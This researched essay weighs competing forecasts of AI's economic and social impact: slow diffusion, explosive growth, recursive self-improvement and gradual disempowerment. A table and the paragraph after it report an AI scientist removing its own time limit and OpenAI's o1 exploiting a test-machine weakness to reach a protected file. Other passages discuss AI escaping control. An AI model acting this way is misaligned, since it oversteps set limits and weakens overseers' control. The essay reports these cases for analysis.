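Critics reply that AI need not spread as slowly as electric motors did. A factory owner had to buy the motors, wire the building and eventually rearrange it, while a new chatbot is available to anyone with a browser on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people often confuse availability with use. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent within three years for personal computers, but this comparison ignores the high price of computers and how many hours people spent using each technology.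 They say generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer, depending on the measure.

A commenter on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology accepts that counts of users can mislead but thinks the newsletter underestimates the spread of AI, because the revenue of AI companies has grown at one of the fastest rates ever. Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups, since few customers keep paying for something they only tried once. But it does not show whether a firm has reorganised its work or merely bought its staff a subscription.

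A more serious difference from electricity is that AI can help people adopt it. A language model can write the code that connects it to a firm's records, draft a training manual and answer questions from confused staff, whereas a motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models have made some products, such as translation apps, almost trivial to develop. They doubt that this will happen everywhere, and in 2025 they cited social media recommendation systems, which still needed about a million lines of conventional code despite decades of progress in machine learning. That example soon became less convincing. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan named software engineering as one of the areas in which AI capabilities were advancing very rapidly. Legal liability and the need for patients' trust are better examples of what slows adoption, because writing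 more code does not resolve them.

The case for slow change weakens further if AI can reorganise firms itself as well as help people do it. A new company could start with AI systems in most positions, so it would have no old procedures to replace and few workers to retrain. It could take customers from established firms that were still testing AI in pilot projects. The slowest managers would no longer hold diffusion to "human speed", because their firms would lose business to competitors.

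Some limits would remain even then. If doctors must follow patients for three years to find out whether a drug keeps them alive, a trial designed by AI will still take three years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that much valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, and that society should not allow AI developers to scale those up rapidly. This argument is strong for medicine and economic policy but weak for advertising or software, where a firm can test thousands of versions in a week. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect different sectors at different times, so a forecast of "decades" may suit hospitals better than software companies. How much the slow sectors hold back the whole economy depends on whether they are bottlenecks for the others.

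The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, rejects the theory more completely. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the theory's claims, beginning with slow diffusion and the "speed limits" on progress. The two sides disagree partly about where the important changes will happen. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the progress inside an AI laboratory that drives the AI 2027 scenario with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on the world outside. If AI can improve itself using only computers and its own research, the habits of hospitals and law firms do not slow that improvement. Those habits matter when the resulting system enters the wider economy, and by then it may be far more capable than anything managers have dealt with before.

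### Common ground and the position in 2026

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which they still describe very different futures. The AI 2027 group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

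The two sides disagree by decades about the timetable but agree on more than this suggests, including many precautions to take now. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may keep failing at some routine tasks for years and still have an economic impact comparable to the internet's. Both sides regard alignment as unsolved and think AI should not control critical systems by itself. They want developers to be more open about their work and to accept independent audits, and they want governments to make sure nobody pursues recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without oversight.

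Recursive self-improvement is also the main exception to Narayanan's forecast. The 2025 essay maintained that the argument for slow effects would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, but *AGI is not a milestone* allowed that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects even if AI still spread slowly. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He said that he took the possibility seriously but was not losing sleep over it, and that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

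This claim is more modest than the original and easier to defend. It also leaves room for the AI 2027 group's forecast, which depends on AI taking over AI research. As long as that research depends on people, the history of electricity and computing is a reasonable guide. That history can't show how long the dependence will last, because neither a dynamo nor a computer of David's day could do the research needed to build its successor.

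Narayanan still expects working life to change in the meantime. He told the researchers in Seoul that the jobs of the future would be radically different and that their field was among the first affected. He advised them to build skills that complement AI. Some people in Silicon Valley have instead decided to make as much money as they can before their skills lose their value. He thinks they will have wasted perhaps the best years in history for learning if AI turns out to amplify human work.

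## The view that advanced AI will disrupt society on a large scale

People who expect AI to disrupt society on a large scale doubt that it will spread as slowly as electricity and computers did. They give three main reasons. AI could take over whole jobs faster than workers can retrain. Firms could copy it like any other software, so the workforce could grow faster than the population. AI could also speed up AI research, which would make the other changes happen sooner.

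One of these could happen without the others. If half the junior staff in insurance offices lost their jobs, it would be a disaster for them even if national output hardly changed. Rapid progress inside AI laboratories might also have little effect outside them for a while.

### Doing whole jobs

A chatbot that drafts a letter still needs someone to ask for the letter, check it and send it. Suppose instead that an insurer gives an AI system the whole job of handling claims. The system reads each claim, asks the customer for any missing photographs, gets a quote for the repair, pays or refuses the claim, and deals with any later complaint. If nobody has to supervise it, the insurer needs fewer claims handlers, even if the system is no better at conversation than the chatbot.

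Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast of this kind. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Neither had happened by October 2026, although researchers had found weaker employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Amodei said only that these outcomes "could" happen, so his forecast would not be proved wrong if neither occurred by May 2030, the end of his range.

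MichaelDickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, goes much further. He argues that AGI would replace human judgement as well as labour in every field, so it would also be better than people at lobbying and regulating. He was writing for animal welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AGI to invent cheap cultivated meat while the farm lobby and regulators carry on as before. He expects close to 100 per cent unemployment even if AI never surpasses a person in the top 1 per cent. A commenter called titotal replied that practical constraints are very hard to foresee, and that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in people's pockets and no astronaut beyond the Moon.

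These writers do not say that disruption will begin when machines pass the Turing test. MichaelDickens never mentions the test. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews a dozen arguments about very fast growth without naming it in the main text, and starts from AI that can replace human labour in most or all economic tasks. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) also omits the test, and describes a possible "turbocharged economy" driven by systems that carry out increasingly ambitious tasks. The lack of large-scale disruption after machines passed a conversation test is therefore not evidence for or against these forecasts, which remain largely untested.

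Forethought expects large numbers of people to lose their jobs on that path while others become billionaires. It accepts that new technology takes time to spread, but argues that uptake can feel sudden once quality passes a certain level. An insurer might refuse for years to use a system that mishandles one claim in twenty, then give it the whole department's work once it mishandles only one in two thousand. Adoption could therefore be slow at first, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe, and still lead to a sudden loss of jobs.

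### Workers that firms can copy

In their review, written at the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output in one year is at least 30 per cent above its previous high. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years.

They think AI could do this because labour is an unusual input. A profitable firm can buy more machines, but investment can't quickly produce more adults. Economists therefore call machines "accumulable" and labour "non-accumulable". The shortage of labour limits what extra machines can achieve, since an accountant with three laptops is hardly more productive than one with two. If an AI system can do the accountant's job, the firm can spend its profits on more AI accountants.

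In the standard models of growth, this creates a feedback loop. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, since one could build a second copy of every factory. The larger economy can also pay for more research, and a good idea raises output in both copies, so output more than doubles. The extra output buys still more workers and machines. On this account, the loop ran through population for most of history, as more output supported more people, who had more ideas. It broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

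Ideas get harder to find, which could stall the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data to calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as a 1 per cent increase in machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 0.68 per cent. Economists usually put the figure close to 1, so growth could accelerate even if land, energy or anything else in fixed supply held output back somewhat.

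They also show that fast growth is possible without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. With some simplifying assumptions, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

At 2023 prices, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI needs about as much computing as the human brain does, on a middling estimate. The economy would then have to invest about 20 per cent of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing, also a respectable estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They admit that explosive growth would look unlikely at those prices. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, so the tenfold difference would disappear in a little over eight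 years. They did not include the cost of robots.

Karpathy's objection to Patel was that computers were labour too and growth stayed at 2 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu would accept this about most inventions, and say the record of cars, electricity and computers should make us doubt that any given technology will cause explosive growth. But they argue that each of those technologies took over only some tasks and still needed people for the rest, so the size of the human workforce continued to limit output. AI that can do nearly everything would remove that limit. If AGI arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 per cent, and think anything below 20 per cent is unreasonably low. They also warn against going much above 50 per cent, because no one has tested the models on an economy remotely like the one AGI would create.

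### The last few tasks

Much of the dispute over growth depends on how many tasks AI leaves undone. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula for this, and their most prominent critics, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, use a slightly different form of it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti expect AI to raise growth much more slowly than Erdil and Besiroglu do.

The formula needs a measure of how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, every task is essential. A hospital with unlimited free scans still needs nurses. Suppose the elasticity is one half, AI does a share *s* of all tasks at almost no cost, and people go on doing the rest exactly as before. Output can then rise at most to

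1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. For an elasticity of one half, this works like a job with steps that follow one another. If a job has ten steps of an hour each and a machine does five of them instantly, the job takes five hours and the same people can do twice as many. If the machine does nine, the job takes one hour and they can do ten times as many.

| Share of tasks automated | Greatest rise in output | Growth this adds each year over 20 years | Greatest rise if the elasticity is 0.3 |
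|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% | 7 times |

Raising the share of tasks that AI does from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90 per cent. Two forecasters who seem to nearly agree, one expecting 90 per cent and the other 99, therefore differ tenfold in the output they predict. Timing matters as much, because a tenfold rise would count as explosive growth only if it took less than about nine years.

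The formula also shows how automation could add little to growth for decades and then a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine automating 1 per cent of today's tasks every year. In the example above, that adds 1 per cent to output in the first year and about 2 per cent in the year when automation passes the halfway mark. Anyone measuring growth in the first fifty years would correctly find that automation made little difference. But going from 90 to 91 per cent automation adds 11 per cent to output, and going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it.

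The table understates the rise in output because it assumes that people stop working once their tasks are automated. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the figure in the second column is squared, so automating 90 per cent of tasks multiplies output by 100 instead of 10. The table also assumes that AI is free and unlimited, which it will never be. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI adds only nine times as much effort to each task as people supply now, even complete automation raises output no more than tenfold. They estimated that the world's computers in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

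The elasticity is in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for capital and labour in the United States that run from 0.45 to 0.87, so one half is near the bottom of their range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates for capital and labour are too high for this purpose, because firms can switch a task from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They also point out that the share of American income paid to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but it is less clear that it applies to software that can take on the other tasks as well.

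The example also complicates MichaelDickens's forecast of near-total unemployment. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, and the people who can do them become more valuable. Human labour loses its value across the board only when *s* gets very close to 1. Amodei's forecast requires much less, because a 23-year-old who has trained to review contracts cannot become an electrician in a month, even if electricians' pay is about to rise sharply.

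### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research might be automated early, and faster research would let AI do everything else sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow down even if machines did all the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added any more researchers or computers. Their test multiplies three quantities:

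return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5 on that scale. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

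Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

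The loop may be closer to sustaining itself than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent implies. The 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points, and the most recent points may have brought more than the early ones. The paper also lists a newer estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself. Other errors go the opposite way. The fourfold gain is the employees' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Research also depends on experiments that use scarce computers, so faster staff do not speed it up in proportion. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying the numbers that AI companies would have to publish to settle the matter.

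In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a good reason for caution. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The absence of a doubling is weak evidence against the feedback loop, because the bottleneck formula suggests that it was too early to expect one. If AI did 26 per cent of research tasks instantly and without human help, and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Even if every researcher freed from those tasks moved to the remaining ones, the figure would be about 1.8. The real gain is probably smaller, because work that Claude "leads" still needs supervision. At a share of 50 per cent, research could go twice as fast without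 anyone moving to other tasks. These figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the next few values of the index matter more than the first.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI research becomes self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. In this model, progress can also be fast without feeding on itself, and growing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. Improvements that spread between companies can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is, which Anthropic's figures alone could not show.

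Forecasters give the faster outcomes less than an even chance, while some people inside the companies expect more. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, and an AI system that could build its successor would not necessarily cause growth in effective computing power to triple.

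Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics. AI may be slower to acquire skills that people find hard to define or test, such as judging which research problem is worth a year's work. A laboratory could then make very rapid progress on its own algorithms with little effect on the wider economy. If the acceleration did reach the rest of society, its speed would make it harder to cope with. Some economists think American factory towns had this problem in the 2000s, when Chinese imports rose sharply and left them little time to adjust. A company with a small technical lead might also gain a great deal of power before regulators understood its technology.

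### Robots, laws and human company

Physical work is an obvious obstacle to automation. AI that can design a kitchen cannot yet fit one, and Erdil and Besiroglu regard slow progress on general-purpose robots as one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth. They reply that published estimates of the extra computing needed to go from the first large economic effects to full automation imply a delay of 30 to 40 years at most. This reply is weaker than they suggest, because a tenfold rise in output over 40 years is growth of only about 6 per cent a year. That is well short of explosive, though far faster than any rich country has sustained. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the final tasks are so valuable that growth would surge once machines took them over, but this assumes that machines will be able to do them.

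Governments could also forbid AI to do certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such bans would last long, because the countries that allowed AI to do those jobs would become so much richer and stronger. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took both abroad, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, which is harder than controlling their use at home. A rule that only a human judge can pass sentence is easy to enforce, and rules like that create the bottlenecks in the formula. Popular opposition can also do more than Erdil and Besiroglu expected in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first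 three months of 2026, and by September Amodei himself was asking the industry to slow down.

People may also want other people to do some tasks even when machines do them better. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but audiences still pay to watch human tournaments. The same may be true of therapists, teachers and nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5 to 10 per cent of present tasks. They calculate that even if the share were 25 per cent, with an elasticity of only one third, output could still rise eightfold once workers had moved to those tasks. They add that a country could expand its armed forces or chip production very quickly even if its citizens spent most of their income on human company and GDP grew slowly. This is a fair point about power, but in making it they give up the claim that growth figures would show the disruption.

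### Weak links

Chad Jones has for years made the more general objection behind all of these. Aghion, Jones and Jones earlier connected it with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever resists automation as everything else gets cheaper. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls tasks that resist automation "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, since someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving even if the computer can solve them in an instant.

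He and Tonetti have tried to measure how much this matters. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Even with that automation, growth never took off, because each wave left other tasks to people. They project that annual growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. Growth does become explosive if they assume that the whole economy starts to improve as quickly as the computer industry has, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

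These dates are much less certain than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated since 1950, a step they call "heroic". They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version in which output was just 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. He thinks economists and AI optimists differ largely because economists see bottlenecks as a serious constraint.

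Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says that growth rises to 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 per cent. Its main objection is that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and uses a century of data in which a few of them always took much longer to automate. Earlier machines did one thing each, so inventors had to automate each difficult task separately, whereas a sufficiently general AI might automate many at once. That would break the historical pattern. If AI can't do this, Jones and Tonetti's slower projection looks sensible. But even Jones's 13 per cent growth would double the economy in less than six years, which seems like more than a little disruption.

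Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a reason to expect modest effects on growth in the medium term. That is a fair summary of his view on growth, but Jones also argues that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner, since an attacker has to break only one link to damage the whole chain. An AI system with superhuman skill in software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could run a hospital.

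## The view that the largest changes may go unseen until late

Altman finds the present calm reassuring, at least for the next few years. Other writers expect much the same calm but take no comfort from it. Daily life shows what AI has done so far, but the stakes depend on what the newest systems can do and how much control people still have over them. Similarly, a pension fund can pay every retired worker on time for years after it has become too short of money to pay the next generation.

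These writers give different reasons why people might recognise the danger late. Progress inside laboratories may get ahead of what the public can see. Every warning sign may be disputable, so no event persuades everybody. Or influence may pass from people to machines in steps that each look ordinary.

### A breakthrough inside a laboratory

Forethought calls one possible path the "silent intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, and people suddenly face superintelligent agents that they may be unable to control. Governments and laws are much the same as today's when AGI arrives. Outsiders might see little beforehand, because a company can do AI research on its own computers without any customers. The public knows how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude "leads" only because Anthropic chose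 to publish the figure.

Forethought thinks AI weaker than AGI will probably change the world first. Today's AI already seems close to what some important transformations would need. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so there should be a period in which AI falls short of AGI but is good enough to change a great deal. Adoption doesn't have to take decades. According to the notes to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT appeared. Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation each went from rare to common in under ten years.

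Commercial pressure is another reason to doubt that the largest changes would go unseen until late. A company would have to get from modest systems to superintelligence without selling much of what it built in between, but companies that need enormous investment have a strong incentive to sell each improvement as soon as it works. A government project, or a company whose research sped up very suddenly, would be under less pressure to sell early.

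Early changes from AI could be large without being visible. Forethought expects that AI may reshape how people find information and make decisions before anyone builds superintelligence, and it describes such AI as infrastructure working in the background. For example, people would see at once that a search tool had improved, but they might never notice that it had changed which sources they trusted.

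Forethought still considers the silent path "unusually perilous", because people would face superintelligence without the help earlier AI could have given with coordination and safety research. It suggests developing AI for those uses sooner. It also suspects that the path gets too much attention because today's world with AGI added is easier to picture than a world that earlier AI has already changed. Lizka, a co-author of the article, warns that if the assumption of a normal world is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless.

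### A fire alarm that never rings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people will fail to agree that AGI is close even if the signs are in plain view. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

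Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. Each glanced at the others, who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm, and that nothing short of a working AGI will convince everybody that AGI is ten, five or two years away.

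Yudkowsky doubts that experts can give advance warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he admits that people have also said "fifty years" and been right. He argues that such a forecast often means only that the expert can't yet see how to do it, which can be true until shortly before someone does it. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

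His prediction of continuing disagreement has held up well. He allowed that a working AGI might serve as the alarm, but that now looks doubtful, because OpenAI's president has announced "the AGI era" and people still disagree about whether any system qualifies.

It is less clear that people need an alarm before they act. Local residents have stopped data centres, and Amodei has asked the industry to slow down, even though there is no general agreement about when AGI will arrive. A government also has more options than the students, who could only speak up or stay in their seats. It can require safety tests without deciding whether AGI is two or twenty years away.

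### Why each milestone seems unimpressive

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the lack of alarm differently. He thinks the AI effect applies to signs of danger as well as signs of intelligence, so that both look mundane once a machine has produced them.

| Sign | What happened | Why it seemed not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Talking like a person | ELIZA, a simple program, fooled some people in the 1960s, and language models are far more fluent | People decide that the Turing test was a bad test |
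| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue did so in 1997 | It relied on searching through huge numbers of moves |
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | One of OpenAI's GPT models did so | It might have seen the answers in training |
| Finding new mathematical proofs | AlphaGeometry found some | It could handle only certain questions in one field |
| Solving a hard scientific problem | AlphaFold predicted how proteins fold | The process seemed mechanical |
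| Removing limits set by its makers | An "AI scientist" from the company Sakana removed its own time limit | Its coding tool fixed errors, and running out of time was an error |

Testers asked OpenAI's o1 model, also known as "Strawberry", to break into a protected file, but they had set up the test badly and the file was out of reach. The model found another weakness in their computer and used it to get the file. OpenAI described this as harmless troubleshooting of the kind it expected, but also as an example of a system gaining resources to reach its goal. Both descriptions were accurate, which is why so few people were alarmed.

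Alexander offers three explanations for the pattern and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence may be easier than people expected, pride may stop people from giving machines credit, and intelligence may always look like search or statistics once people understand how it works. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape, and people leave the problem to cybersecurity staff. He writes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". But he concedes that some dismissals were right, since nobody should have concluded from ELIZA that the problem of intelligence was solved.

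We cannot tell from the dismissals alone whether people were biased or the milestones were poor measures. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect many of them to be correct. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He thinks Deep Blue mainly showed that a computer could play chess without methods that worked on other problems. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, impressed him more because it used relatively general techniques.

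A better check is whether a machine can also do the other things the milestone was supposed to indicate. Deep Blue could not, so people were right to discount it. Researchers reasonably suspected that a language model had seen the pronoun puzzles in training. If so, models should have struggled with new sentences, but Alexander says that, as far as he knows, nobody still claims they can't use pronouns correctly.

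Judging each success separately can still mislead people. Suppose an observer gives a system a 5 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. If it is, it will pass any test, and if it isn't, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test by some trick. One pass should raise the observer's estimate only to about 10 per cent, so it is reasonable to be unimpressed. If the same system passes five tests that need unrelated tricks, the estimate should rise to about 63 per cent, but an observer who forgot the earlier passes would still put it at about 10 per cent.

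This calculation doesn't apply directly to Alexander's list, because different machines produced most of the successes. Even a language model that passes all five tests may have used the same trick each time, such as recalling similar examples from its training. The pattern he describes is real, but discounting the combined abilities of one system is stronger evidence of bias than discounting a chess computer.

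### Influence lost in ordinary steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how the gradual loss of control that Karpathy expects could happen without a breakthrough or AI systems planning to seize power. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and votes and purchases will also have less influence. Firms and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to those that do not.

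Their argument could apply to a parliament, for example. Suppose a committee receives 4,000 submissions on a tax bill and its staff use AI to summarise them. The summaries are good, so the following year the staff let the system draft amendments. Ministries and lobbyists use AI too, and bills become longer and more complicated. Members start asking the system to explain existing law because they no longer have time to work it out themselves. They set up an oversight board, but it needs another AI system to follow what the first one is doing. Members still debate and vote, and elections take place on schedule. Each step saves money or prevents mistakes, and nobody ever proposes giving up control.

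Meanwhile, the state comes to depend less on its voters. As AI does more of the work, more tax revenue comes from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. Human police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do, but automated forces might not refuse. If legislators later wanted to take back control of lawmaking, they would still have the legal power but might lack the knowledge, and voters would have fewer ways to force them to try.

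*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence, but it treats this as an existential concern only if they permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement. A parliament that could still switch off the system and write its own laws would only have delegated some work.

Conditions might seem good while this was happening. Kulveit and colleagues describe a period of fast growth, lower crime and more efficient public services. They also give a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The early rise fits the bottleneck argument, and it would give workers little reason to suspect trouble.

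*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large set of real conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the assistant as an authority and apparently using its scripts word for word in personal decisions. Conversations with the potential for this kind of disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, though the cause is uncertain. This early evidence is about individuals and does not show that institutions have lost control to AI, since people who rely on an assistant in personal decisions can still vote independently.

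*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. Wages might disappear, but profits would go to the owners, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The likely result would be that a few people gained extreme power, not that everyone lost power. If AI were reliably truthful, it could also warn political leaders and company heads that they were about to lose control. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but the many people who owned little could still lose theirs.

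The same critique argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and doubts that the process would stay quiet, since he thinks such scenarios wrongly treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on AI. He expects professionals who lose their jobs to AI to be better placed to organise than many earlier workers, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict by itself. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces might stop protests before they had any effect. That could be true late in the process, but it does not explain why people would stay quiet at the start, when the state still needed them.

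### What would count against this view

A theory that predicts no visible signs is hard to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They say that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence, not earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They were discussing what AI systems will want, not whether people will see AGI coming, but the objection applies here too. If a theory predicts calm, more calm can't disprove it or give us a reason to prefer it to Altman's view, which also predicts calm.

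Some versions of this view are easier to test than others. On the silent path, AI has only modest effects before the breakthrough, so that version would be wrong if weaker systems transformed the economy or politics first. Yudkowsky claims that no sign will win general agreement before AGI exists. An event that convinced nearly everyone in time to act would refute him, and he grants that this could happen, though he can't see how. Alexander says only that he can't quite rule out public indifference. Indifference would look much less plausible if an AI system did something that people had long feared and they remained alarmed. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an early test of whether they would.

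Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring gradual disempowerment by tracking how much of GDP goes to workers and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complicated laws become, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly suggests long-term studies that might detect a loss of human control over military AI before the worst effects. Kulveit and colleagues do not say what result would make them abandon their theory, but their argument implies that if AI took over most work and governments remained as responsive to ordinary people as before, they would be wrong about how much people's influence depends on being needed. The result might become clear only after it was too late to change course.

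All four views can explain a calm year or two, so a general impression that life went on does not show which is right. They differ on four questions of fact: whether machines passed the Turing test, what followed in daily life, what followed in the economy, and whether later milestones also caused little disruption. If no machine has passed, there is no precedent yet. If one has, the precedent supports a forecast of little visible change only if daily life and the economy stayed much the same, and the support is stronger if more capable systems also arrived without much disturbance.

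## Whether machines have passed the Turing test

In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of how well computers would do, but people have often treated it as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of its questioners.

Turing compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so the pass mark depends on how often men fool the interrogator. If men did so in 40 games out of 100, a machine would have to succeed in about 40. Researchers who use the three-party test usually set a simpler pass mark of 50 per cent, the rate expected if the interrogator guessed at random. The five-minute limit also comes from Turing's forecast, and his rules for the game set no time limit.

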